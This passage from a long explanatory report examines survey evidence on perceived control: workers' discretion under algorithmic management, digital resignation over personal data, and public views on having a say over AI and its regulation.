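Even a large allowance for fear wouldn't remove the whole gap in Asia. Taking 25 points off the Chinese and Vietnamese figures for every institution would leave people trusting about 2.9 to 3.8 of the six, still more than in Japan or Taiwan. Some of the remaining gap may come from lower standards. In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments*, Zhou (2024) used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, and found that people under authoritarian rule tended to rate trust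 and government responsiveness by lower standards. Zhou also surveyed Beijing and Taipei, which share much of their language and culture, and studied Taiwan's economic history. Zhou concluded that the likely cause was fast economic growth, not authoritarian government itself. If so, standards also differ between fast-growing and stagnant democracies, which makes their answers hard to compare even when people aren't afraid to respond honestly.

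Vignettes can't remove the effect of fear, because fear breaks response consistency. A woman afraid to criticize her government may claim "some say" for herself but still admit that Moses, who is fictional, has none. Her corrected score would then be too high. If she thinks it unwise to call any citizen powerless, she will raise Moses's rating too, and the correction will treat her caution as a low standard.

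## How much control do workers report when software manages them?

Workers who are closely managed by software report less control over their work and more stress than similar workers who aren't, though for most the difference is small. British employees' control over their tasks has fallen a good deal since 1992, but the fall began before this kind of software was common, so software can't fully explain it.

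### Demands and control

Much of the research on control at work builds on a model that Robert Karasek published in 1979. He argued that heavy demands do the most harm to people who can't decide how to meet them. The model sorts jobs by their demands, such as pace and workload, and by *decision latitude*, which combines the authority to make decisions with the chance to use one's skills.

| | High control | Low control |
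|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | Active: a surgeon with a full list | High strain: a call-centre agent with a long queue and a fixed script |
| **Low demands** | Low strain: a piano tuner who books his own visits | Passive: a night guard at an empty car park |

The model predicts most strain in high-strain jobs and most learning in active ones. A simple version of the first prediction is

strain = *a* + *b* × demands − *c* × control − *d* × (demands × control)

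One more unit of demands then adds *b* − *d* × control to a worker's strain. If *d* is above zero, control acts as a buffer, so ten extra calls an hour strain an agent with a script more than an agent without one. If *d* is zero, the extra calls strain both equally, although the agent without a script is still better off overall. A 2010 review by Jan Häusser and colleagues found consistent support for separate effects of demands and control on well-being, but only weak support for the buffering effect.

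The European Working Conditions Survey (EWCS) measures control over work by asking whether workers can choose the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. These questions are more concrete than asking how much control people have over their lives, because workers can answer them from daily experience of their jobs.

None of these questions asks whether workers have a say in how the organisation is run, so surveys ask separately about consultation and influence over wider decisions. A laboratory technician, for example, may process samples in any order he likes and still have no influence over whether the hospital closes his laboratory.

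### Britain since 1992

The best long series on task discretion comes from the British Skills and Employment Survey, which asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. Each question has four possible answers, and employees have "high discretion" if their average answer rounds to "a great deal". Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *What is Happening to Participation at Work* that 44% of employees had high discretion in 2012 and 34% in 2024. Each survey included about 3,000 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points for the change, so chance can't explain a ten-point fall. A change in interview method can't explain it either, because the comparison uses only face-to-face interviews. However, only 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part.

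Discretion had already dropped sharply between 1992 and 2001, then held steady until 2012. Algorithmic management spread mainly in the late 2010s, with apps for drivers and couriers, so it can't have caused the first drop. It may have contributed to the drop after 2012, but the survey report doesn't test that.

Managers and professionals have much more discretion than sales staff, machine operators and cleaners. The gap widened between 2012 and 2017, but since then high-skilled workers have also lost discretion. The recent fall was steepest among associate professionals (a group that includes technicians), care workers and sales staff. Women had overtaken men by 2012 but had fallen behind again by 2024, partly because so many of them work in care and sales.

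In 2024, 74% of British employees said their employer held meetings where staff could express their views, a higher share than in any earlier survey. But only 28% said they had a great deal or quite a lot of say in decisions that affected their work, slightly fewer than in 1992. Counting consultation schemes would therefore give the false impression that workers' influence was growing.

Having a say in decisions also appears to matter more to people than discretion over tasks. Among employees with high influence over decisions, 70% were very or completely satisfied with their jobs, compared with 38% of those with little or none. The figures were 64% for employees with high task discretion and 46% for those with low task discretion. But being satisfied may lead workers to rate their influence more highly, so these gaps don't establish causation.

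### Europe since 2005

The EWCS results are more mixed. The 2024 round, described in *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, consisted of 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Workers' ability to influence how their organisation does things, and to apply their own ideas, has declined among both men and women. The survey's index of "skills and discretion" has risen since 2010, but this doesn't contradict the British trend, because the rise came from training and the use of skills, which the index combines with discretion.

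Workers have gained control over their working time. According to Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, the share of workers who can rarely or never take a break when they wish fell from 37% in 2005 to 29% in 2024. The share of employees who can adapt their hours within limits rose from 16% in 2010 to 22% in 2024, though employers still set the hours of about six in ten employees.

Managers, professionals and technicians score highest on the index, and workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, score lowest. About half of employees in finance, education and public administration say their employer usually consults them on improving how work is done, compared with 30% or fewer in agriculture, commerce and transport. Transport workers are also the least likely to say they can influence decisions that are important for their work.

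### What the software does

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign work and to monitor, rate or discipline workers. For example, a warehouse system might send a picker to the next shelf, time her walk, rank her against her colleagues and drop her from Saturday's roster if she ranks too low.

The largest survey of workers on the subject is AIM-WORK, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Interviewers telephoned 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, using random mobile numbers. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report how many workers face each digital monitoring and algorithmic management practice.

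| Function | Practice | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigning** | Allocates shifts or hours | 24% |
| | Allocates tasks | 21% |
| | Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| | Sets the pace of work | 5% |
| **Monitoring** | Records working hours | 37% |
| | Records entry and exit | 36% |
| **Rating** | Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| | Uses customer ratings to hand out work | 4% |
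| **Rewarding and disciplining** | Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| | Can cancel shifts after low scores | 7% |

Other surveys give very different totals. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. A firm counted if it had any one of fifteen tools, even if the tool only recorded working time or did not affect most of its staff. Across the six countries, 14% of managers said their firm had software to sanction poor performance, and 23% said it had software to reward good performance.

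The EWCS figures are lower than those from AIM-WORK. Eurofound's *A new world of work* finds that a computer program monitors the performance of 17% of workers to at least some extent, allocates tasks to 16% and determines the working times of 10%. The wording probably explains part of the difference. AIM-WORK asks whether a digital device automatically allocates people's shifts. A nurse who receives her manager's roster through an app might say yes to that, but she would be less likely to say that a program determines when she works.

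The EWCS also asks whether workers can contest what the software decides. About 26% of workers said a program decides some parts of their work, and just over half of those workers knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. That question comes closer to measuring actual influence than most, because it asks whether workers could object if they wanted to.

### Autonomy and stress

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by their exposure to four kinds of control: monitoring of their location and movements, monitoring of their computer activity, automated direction, and automated evaluation. They compared each group with workers who use digital devices but face little or no such control. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, adjusted for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, income and several other traits. Autonomy here means choosing the order, method and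 speed of tasks.

| Group | Share of workers | Autonomy | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four kinds** | 2% | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| **Location monitoring and direction** | 7% | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| **Activity monitoring and evaluation** | 9% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| **Milder combinations** | 42% | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| **No digital tools at all** | 6% | −0.17 | −0.07 |

Workers under all four kinds of control fit Karasek's high-strain type, with less autonomy and more stress than the comparison group. Even for them the gap is modest. If autonomy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen worker from the comparison group would have more of it than a randomly chosen worker from this group a little under 60% of the time. Office workers whose software tracks their activity and scores them barely differ from the comparison group in autonomy or stress.

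People who use no digital tools also report low autonomy, but less stress than any other group in the table, a combination that resembles Karasek's passive type. They report less autonomy than most workers managed by software, so working without software does not guarantee control.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined each practice separately and found that low autonomy was most strongly linked to software directing tasks and setting the pace. Autonomy tended to be lower when workers faced several practices at once. Their study also uses AIM-WORK, so it refines the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

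Another analysis of the same survey, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), found the harmful associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. In western Europe the links with job quality were generally neutral. The study attributes this difference to labour market institutions. German case studies lend some support, having found that works councils limit what employers may monitor. But eastern European countries also have more workers under the most intensive control, and their employers may use the same tools differently.

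### What a single survey can't show

All of these surveys questioned each worker once, so they can't show whether autonomy fell when the software arrived. The software may be more common in jobs that already had little autonomy. For example, 60% of lorry drivers have tracking systems in their vehicles, but drivers with delivery schedules had little choice about the order of their stops even before they had trackers.

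In the AIM-WORK results, workers under all four kinds of control earn about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but this gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for their occupations and other traits. The autonomy gap hardly shrinks under the same adjustment, which makes it more credible. However, the occupational categories are very broad. "Plant and machine operators" includes both train drivers and people who tend a bottling line, and an employer may find it easier to automate supervision of the bottling work because it leaves so little to decide.

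Stress could also affect the answers directly, since an exhausted worker may notice restrictions that a rested colleague ignores. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same workers before and after their employer introduces a system, along with similar workers at sites that get it a year later. That design would still only compare the software with the management that came before it, which will have already given some workers little control.

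### Ride-hailing drivers

Lindsey Cameron, an American management scholar, studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years and found that many liked working for an algorithm and felt that it gave them choices. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Cameron explains that the app splits the work into small steps and offers a narrow choice at many of them. Drivers decide when to log on, whether to head for an area with higher fares and whether to accept the next request. The company still sets the fares, decides which requests drivers see and can remove them from the app.

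Some drivers followed the app's nudges, while others tried to get around them by manipulating the information they gave it. Cameron found that both groups came to see themselves as skilful agents and put more effort into work that served the company. Her argument extends that of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who saw machinists on piece rates turn their production targets into a game and so push themselves harder than a supervisor could have pushed them.

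The drivers' sense of control is at least partly accurate, unlike the illusions of control that psychologists produce in laboratories. A driver who turns down a long trip to the airport changes how his evening goes. He makes dozens of such decisions in a shift, but none of them affects how the company calculates his pay. If a survey asked him about the order, method and speed of his work, he might honestly report a fair amount of control. He would probably answer differently if it asked about his say in the company's decisions.

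AIM-WORK provides tentative evidence that this pattern extends beyond ride-hailing. Before adjustment, employees under all four kinds of control score 0.32 standard deviations lower on autonomy than the comparison group. Among the self-employed, many of whom may work through apps, the gap is only 0.14. Yet the gap in stress is almost as large for the self-employed (0.18) as for employees (0.23). Intensive control may strain self-employed workers without making them feel much less free. Some of them may also have chosen the software themselves to organise their day, and the survey doesn't distinguish them from those who had it imposed on them.

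### Who gains discretion

Some workers gain discretion from software, and the clearest evidence concerns managers. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use algorithmic management tools said the tools improved their decisions, which they attributed partly to having more autonomy. For example, a restaurant manager who can redo the week's roster in two minutes has more options, though her waiters may have fewer if she now changes their shifts at a day's notice.

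Workers who choose to use AI tools are also in a different position from workers whom software directs. In AIM-WORK, 30% of EU workers had used AI at work in the past year, mostly chatbots that they chose to use themselves, and most said it made their work easier. On average, employees who use AI along with computers and mobile devices face fewer than one of the eight automated practices, while those whose only digital tool is a mobile device face 1.6. Easier work doesn't necessarily mean more discretion, but a translator who can decide when to use a chatbot has at least kept control of her method.

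The managers' reports may also overstate their autonomy. More than a quarter of those who use the tools said that not being able to follow the software's logic was a problem in their workplace, and a similar share said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. A manager who approves recommendations she can't explain may feel more autonomous even though the software is making more of her decisions.

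## Why do people give up on controlling their data?

Most people say they want control over their personal data, yet many trade it for a grocery discount or free Wi-Fi. Researchers call this mismatch the *privacy paradox*. One explanation is *digital resignation*, which means wanting control over one's data but believing one can't have it. Resigned people have good reason to doubt that they can control what companies do with their data, though some could do more than they think to limit online tracking.

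### Fair trade, indifference or resignation

Marketers usually describe data sharing as a fair trade, in which shoppers exchange their data for something they value more. Others conclude that people don't really care about privacy, even if they tell pollsters they do. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* objects that treating disclosure as proof of indifference lets firms justify acting against consumers' interests. That risk is a reason to be careful about inferring indifference, but it isn't evidence that people care about privacy.

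In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper proposed resignation as an alternative to both accounts. Their telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users included two statements, mixed in with others so that the connection between them wasn't obvious. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and 65% agreed with "I've come to accept that I have little control" over it. Turow and colleagues classed the 58% who agreed with both as resigned. The other shares in the table follow from these three figures.

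| | Accepts having little control | Doesn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants control** | 58% (resigned) | 26% |
| **Doesn't agree** | 7% | 9% |

Only 16% did not say they wanted control, so few people were openly indifferent, although it takes no effort to say you want control. The 58% who agreed with both statements is only slightly more than the 55% or so expected if the two answers were unrelated (0.84 × 0.65), because both views are popular. People who tend to agree with any statement also count as resigned. The measure leaves out a campaigner who thinks marketers hold all the power but refuses to accept it.

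More recent figures show that a sense of powerlessness is common. In a 2023 survey by Pew Research Center, 73% of American adults said they had little or no control over what companies do with their data, and 79% said the same of the government. These answers don't show whether people have given up.

Turow and colleagues found that few people considered it fair to trade personal data for benefits. They described three exchanges, such as letting a shop monitor what customers do online in return for free Wi-Fi. Only 4% of people approved of all three, and average approval was 21%. In one of the three, companies collected information "without my knowing", wording that encourages people to reject it. But when the interviewers asked about a concrete offer, discounts from their usual supermarket in exchange for a record of all their purchases, 43% said they would accept.

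Acceptance fell to 33% if the supermarket would infer whether people tend to buy low-fat food, and to 19% if it would infer their racial or ethnic background. Turow and colleagues take this drop as evidence against the fair-trade account. The drop seems at least as consistent with that account, since people who turn down a worse deal are weighing what they would give up against what they would get.

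The survey also gives little reason to think that resignation *causes* people to hand over data. Among those who accepted the supermarket's offer, 57% were resigned, compared with 58% of the whole sample. Accepting discounts had a correlation of −0.01 with resignation and 0.56 with believing that such exchanges are fair. Turow and colleagues reply that resigned people far outnumber believers in the trade, so a person who gives up data is more likely to be resigned than to believe in it. But that would be true of any attitude that 58% of people hold. Resignation might matter more where refusing is harder. A parent, for example, can't refuse the app her child's school uses for homework as easily as a shopper can turn down a loyalty card.

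### Do companies encourage resignation?

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) argue that resignation is a rational response to corporate surveillance, and that routine business practices encourage it. Privacy policies are a good example. In the 2015 survey, 65% of people did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. Turow and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that reading every policy one encounters online would take 25 days a year. Some lawyers who write these policies have told Turow that the policies are not meant for ordinary people to understand.

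Someone who opens a privacy policy, can't understand it and clicks "accept" learns that trying is a waste of time. The company keeps collecting her data and has little reason to make the next policy clearer. If Draper and Turow are right, people feel they have little control partly because of how companies design their services, and informing customers better would not be enough to increase their sense of control.

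But the fact that companies benefit from resignation doesn't show that they cause it. A company could test whether they do by giving a random group of customers a one-page notice and a single working opt-out button, then comparing that group's resignation with other customers'.

### Privacy cynicism

In *Privacy cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) define the term as an attitude of "uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust" towards how online services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. They developed the concept from earlier research and discussions with German internet users in 2014, including twelve focus groups of eight people each.

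Hoffmann and colleagues see cynicism as a way of coping. People feel uncomfortable using a service they believe is harmful, and deciding that no precaution would help eases the discomfort. The researchers doubt that people hand over data because they trust the companies, since there is little sign of such trust. Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem enough to explain it either, because people report a great deal of concern. The researchers think cynicism applies mainly to institutions. People do take precautions against stalkers or prying acquaintances, whose behaviour is easier to understand than a data broker's.

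Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann, in a later chapter also called *Privacy cynicism*, count resignation as a fourth dimension. For example, a woman who uses an app to track her sleep might suspect the company of selling her data (mistrust), not know what it collects (uncertainty) and see no way to stop it (powerlessness). She would reach resignation only when she stopped bothering with the privacy settings.

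Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini measured these dimensions in a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany. According to a summary in *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021), powerlessness was the most common and resignation the least, so many Germans felt powerless without having given up. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) reports in its review of this research that only resignation predicted less protective behaviour. Asking people how much control they have, as Pew does, measures something closest to powerlessness, so it is a poor guide to how many have stopped trying.

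### Do cynical people protect themselves less?

Two American surveys disagree about the effect of cynicism. *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* (2024) surveyed 993 people and found that cynical people protected their privacy less. People who felt more vulnerable to data breaches took more precautions if they were less cynical but fewer if they were more cynical, as one would expect if cynicism leads people to give up.

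Wang and colleagues used the same short scale with 1,398 social media users from an opt-in panel and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between cynicism and taking precautions against companies and governments. People who worried more about privacy tended to take more precautions, and this link was slightly stronger among cynical people.

The scale itself may be at fault, because it may partly measure indifference, the explanation that resignation researchers set out to reject. One of its three statements is "I am not particularly motivated to protect my private information online". A person who has given up would agree, but so would someone who never cared or who thinks her settings already protect her. In this sample, people with higher cynicism scores were more confident that they could protect themselves from institutions (a correlation of 0.33), saw more benefit in sharing data with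 them (0.31), and were slightly less concerned. This pattern seems more consistent with contentment than with defeat.

The paradox may also be smaller than it first appeared. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between concern about institutions and precautions against them was 0.25. By this measure, concern accounts for about 6% of the differences in how much people protect themselves (0.25² ≈ 0.06). The link is weak, but people who were more concerned tended to take more precautions. Early studies often compared a vague worry with a specific act, such as concern about "online privacy" with using one's real name on a website. Someone who is very worried about advertisers may still use their real name so that old friends can find them.

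The exact size of such effects is uncertain. In *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of online privacy, including one on the privacy paradox. About two-thirds of the original effects were significant and in the same direction, but only a third replicated exactly.

Research on AI voice assistants is similarly mixed. Wang and colleagues describe one study in which more worried users disclosed just as much to the assistant as others did. In another, people who worried about their smart speakers were more likely to turn them off during private conversations or delete the recordings. Both studies measured concern rather than resignation, so they don't show whether resignation works the same way for AI.

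### Is resignation accurate?

If resigned people understand their situation correctly, those who know more about it should be more resigned. Turow and colleagues gave people thirteen true-or-false statements about what marketers can do and what the law allows. Half of the sample got six or fewer right, and people with higher scores were more likely to be resigned. People who had been to college were also more often resigned than those who hadn't.

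In the German survey, people with better internet skills were less cynical, which seems to contradict this. But having internet skills is different from knowing the rules. An office worker who learns to block trackers finds a way to protect her data, but if she then learns that her pharmacy may legally sell a record of the cough medicine she buys, she finds a practice she can't prevent. This resembles the difference between internal and external efficacy. Better skills also didn't remove the German respondents' mistrust.

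*Inequalities in privacy cynicism*, by Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, also treats cynicism as a response to real limits on what users can do. It names five kinds of constraint: interpersonal, cultural, technological, economic and political. For example, someone whose friends all use one messaging service can't switch to a more private one on their own.

The alternative is that resignation makes people powerless, because those who expect to fail don't try. If so, changing that expectation should change their behaviour. Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023), in *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, tested this in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to see different combinations of three messages, or none, and questioned them again two weeks and two months later.

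A message acknowledging that people were tired of privacy issues and saying that protection was simple and effective did not reduce *privacy fatigue*, a mixture of exhaustion and cynicism. On a seven-point scale, fatigue averaged 3.82 among people who saw the message and 3.73 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The group that saw only this message rejected cookies more often two weeks later than it had at the start. But it had started well below the group that saw no message and only rose to the same level, so the gain may not mean much.

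Another message taught people step by step how to turn off personalised advertising, accept only necessary cookies and install a tracker blocker. Immediately afterwards, their confidence in protecting themselves was higher, at 4.65 out of 7 compared with 4.34 for everyone else. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always), their use of tools against tracking rose from 2.15 to 2.66 over two months, while other people's rose from 2.13 to 2.36. The extra gain was small, and these results cover only the 465 people who stayed to the end. Still, practical instruction changed what people did after reassurance had failed to change how they felt, so at least some of their powerlessness came from not knowing how to protect themselves.

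It isn't clear whether the lesson worked by making people more confident in themselves or in the tools. In an earlier Dutch study of 928 people, *Insights From Panel Data* (2021), participants had some faith in protective measures but little in their own ability. According to Wang and colleagues, people's faith in the measures, but not in themselves, predicted who used them. So it matters whether the tools work. A tracker blocker stops some new data from reaching advertisers, but it doesn't recover what brokers have already sold or stop a supermarket from recording what its customers buy.

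People who are resigned can also be right that they have no influence alone but wrong that they would have none together. One shopper who refuses a loyalty card won't change the supermarket's policy. But if the 84% who want control over their data all refused, or voted on the issue, companies and governments would have to respond. If each of them assumes that nothing can change, nobody organises and the assumption comes true. The surveys can't show how often this happens, because their questions cover cookies and settings, not votes, complaints or campaigns.

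### If people stopped worrying

Concern about data would normally fall when people gain more control over it, but it could also fall because resigned people stop wanting control, a case of adaptive preference. If a third of the resigned people in the 2015 survey stopped caring about privacy, they would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, and the resigned share would drop from 58% to about 39%. An analyst who tracked only that share would report a large improvement, even though nobody had gained control.

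Information can lower concern too. Boerman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which adults learned about the technology and law of data collection. Although the companies hadn't changed anything, participants came to see the problem as less serious, which made them less inclined to reject cookies or turn off personalisation.

In 2023, Pew found that 71% of US adults were worried about how the government uses their data, up from 64% in 2019. If such figures start to fall, researchers will need to measure separately whether people still want control and whether they think they have it. They will also need a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as asking a sample of companies to delete someone's data and seeing how many do.

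## Do people feel they have a say over AI?

In June 2025, 57% of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it does. Many of these answers are partly guesses, because people often don't know where AI affects them. But in November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities got to decide directly whether to restrict the data centers that run AI, and nearly all of them chose restrictions.

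Headlines about control over AI tend to merge four questions: whether people can keep AI out of their own lives, whether they have a say in a particular setting such as a hospital, whether they can influence how companies develop AI, and whether they expect government to regulate it well. A woman may be able to turn off the AI assistant on her phone but not know whether her hospital uses AI to analyze her scans. She may also doubt that any AI company cares what she thinks, yet trust the government to regulate them well.

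### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew Research Center asks people how much control they think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". The five answers range from "a great deal" to "none", with no "not sure" option. In a second question, people can say "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", that they are comfortable with the amount they have, or that they are "not sure".

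| | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Have a great deal or quite a bit of control** | 14% | 13% |
| **Have some** | 27% | 30% |
| **Have not too much or none** | 59% | 57% |
| **Would like more** | 55% | 61% |
| **Comfortable with the amount** | 19% | 17% |
| **Not sure** | 26% | 21% |

The amount of control Americans felt they had hardly changed in those ten months, but the share wanting more control rose by six points. Most of that rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share wanting more control rose only from 74% to 78%. So Americans may have been forming an opinion about AI more than becoming less satisfied with the control they had.

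### Users and non-users

Frequent users of AI worry about it less. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of people who interact with AI at least several times a day are more concerned than excited about it, compared with 62% of those who do so less than several times a week. It breaks down how much control people feel they have only by demographic group, and those results conflict.

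| | Interact with AI at least several times a day | Have little or no control |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 30** | 33% | 42% |
| **65 and older** | 19% | 74% |
| **Postgraduate degree** | 46% | 62% |
| **High school or less** | 20% | 54% |

Across age groups, using AI seems to go with feeling more in control of it, but across education levels it seems to go with feeling slightly less in control. Perhaps educated people who use AI often are also more aware of how many other systems assess them without their consent. The figures can't confirm this or show whether regular users feel more in control than other people of the same age and education.

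Older people's answers also show why surveys should ask separately how much control people feel they have and whether they want more. Although 74% of people over 65 feel they have little or no control, they are no more likely than people under 30 to want more (59% in both groups). Only 7% of people over 65 are comfortable with the control they have, and 32% aren't sure what they want.

### The public and the experts

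AI experts feel somewhat more in control of AI than the public does. In 2024 Pew asked 1,013 people who worked on AI in the United States the same questions it asked the public, finding the experts through the programmes of 21 conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in daily life* that 46% of the experts felt they had little or no control over AI in their own lives, compared with 59% of the public. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how well these experts represent their field.

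Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control, but 26% of the public were unsure, compared with only 4% of experts. Excluding unsure respondents, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control.

Experts at universities and at private companies were about equally likely to feel they had little or no control (47% and 46%). But 61% of the university experts wanted more control, compared with 50% of those in companies, so the wish for more control depends on more than how much people think they have. Company researchers may be more comfortable with the people who do have control because some of those people are their colleagues.

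Of the experts, 79% believed that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did. If the experts are right, many people underestimate their contact with AI and were rating their control over chatbots and voice assistants, which they can avoid, but not over the software that filters their email or screens their loan applications.

### A say in healthcare

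Questions about a single setting are easier to interpret. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how much of a say they have "over whether a doctor or other healthcare provider uses artificial intelligence (AI)" in their care, this time with "not sure" as an option.

| Say over AI in their healthcare | Share |
|---|---|
| **A great deal** | 9% |
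| **Quite a bit** | 8% |
| **Some** | 16% |
| **Not too much** | 34% |
| **None** | 20% |
| **Not sure** | 14% |

On the healthcare question, 53% after rounding said they had little or no say, slightly fewer than the 57% who reported little or no control over AI in their lives on the 2025 question. Excluding those who were unsure, the healthcare figure is about 62%. The extra "not sure" option seems to have drawn mostly people who would otherwise have chosen "some", since 30% chose "some" on the 2025 question and "some" and "not sure" together also come to 30% on the healthcare question. The two questions differ in other ways, so this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that some people who answer "some control" don't know how much they have.

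When Pew asked whether people were comfortable with their say over AI in healthcare, 63% wanted more, 21% were comfortable and 16% weren't sure.

Few adults can have had much practice exercising a say over AI in their healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% of adults knew of a provider using AI in their care, 37% thought none had and 46% weren't sure. Yet 86% rated how much say they had. So at least 70% of adults gave a rating without knowing of any occasion when they could have used their say.

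The ratings can still be accurate. A man can't object to his radiologist running his scan through AI software if nobody tells him, so he would be right to report having no say. Most people seem to see this connection, since 72% think it very or extremely important that providers tell them when they use AI. But a rating can't show what would happen if he did object. The clinic might readily have a person read the scan instead, or it might have no other way to read it. A survey could find out by asking people whether they have ever asked a provider not to use AI and, if so, what the provider did.

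The answers also differ by ethnicity. Pew Research Center finds that 60% of white adults feel they have little or no say over AI in their healthcare, compared with 43% of black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. The 2025 question about AI in people's lives produced a similar gap. Hospitals are unlikely to consult Hispanic patients more than white ones, so the gap probably has other causes. White Americans are older on average, which may explain part of it. The groups may also judge their say by different standards. In the vignette study of American respondents, black and Hispanic people rated the same amount of political say as greater than white people did.

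### Influence over how AI develops

Pollsters have asked much less about whether people can influence the development of AI. The closest question in the Pew surveys is about whose views AI designers take into account. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 40% of the public thought designers take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well, and a quarter or fewer thought the same about the views of Asian, Black or Hispanic adults. About four in ten weren't sure.

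Whether designers consider people's perspectives resembles perceived responsiveness more than influence. A designer may consider women's needs carefully because women buy the product, even if no woman outside the company can change it. The experts, who know the designers best, were more confident that designers consider men's perspectives (75%) than women's (44%).

The daily chatbot users interviewed in three countries felt stronger in their own lives but powerless over where AI is heading. The survey questions about personal control would not measure this powerlessness.

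### Confidence in government

Confidence that government will regulate AI is a form of political trust, and people can have it without having a say. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, so wider chatbot use has not brought more confidence in AI regulation.

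Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, while in the earlier survey Republicans were more sceptical. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so people's answers probably depend partly on who is in office, as trust in government generally does.

Outside the United States, the OECD's 2025 trust survey asked people to think about "how government agencies could use AI in the future" and rate their confidence in six outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as confident in the averages reported in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

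| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| **Services better tailored to individual needs** | 43% |
| **Lower costs** | 42% |
| **Humans keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas** | 37% |
| **Fair and unbiased treatment** | 35% |
| **Openness about where government uses AI** | 34% |
| **Protection of personal information** | 32% |

On each item, between 9% and 11% of people answered "don't know", and up to a quarter either did so or chose the midpoint. Overall, 35% weren't confident in any of the six outcomes. About three in ten of those who said they knew AI well enough to explain it were confident in at least five outcomes, compared with one in ten of those least familiar with it. This difference may partly reflect education, since more educated people tend to be more familiar with AI and to trust government more.

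Human oversight is the outcome closest to control, but it means control by officials. If a caseworker reviews every benefit decision that a program recommends, the claimant may still have no more say than before. The same survey has two questions about public voice. One is about having a say in government, and the other is about whether a government would be likely to adopt the views people express in a public consultation, which 32% think it would. Neither question mentions AI, so the survey can't show whether people feel less able to influence AI policy than, say, housing policy.

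Another OECD survey, *Risks That Matter*, asked in 2024 about AI in welfare systems. 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications would be good for users, 25% thought it wouldn't and 30% were uncertain. Only 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess applications only when it was safe and trustworthy. These questions are again about how well officials will behave, and someone could answer yes to all of them without expecting to be consulted.

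In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss the future of AI in the European Union, and a report summarised their views. Taking part may have made them feel heard, but whether they had any influence depends on what policymakers did with the report.

### Easy yeses

Pew's questions make it easy to ask for more control, because respondents can do so without giving anything up and the only other definite answer is that they are comfortable with things as they are. Someone who has never thought about the matter has little reason not to ask for more. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think-tank post by a pollster, has a more extreme example, a statement that few executives seem likely to reject. Among business owners and executives, 86% agreed that "full ownership and control" over the AI systems, data and models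 they use should be a priority.

When surveys ask people what worries them most about AI, loss of control ranks below some other concerns. The same post reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked to choose between that and AI escaping human control. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words, and 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, while 8% mentioned having no control over AI and another 9% mentioned AI taking over. People can want more control without it being their main worry, so these figures don't contradict the 61%, but they suggest that many of those people don't see control as a pressing concern.

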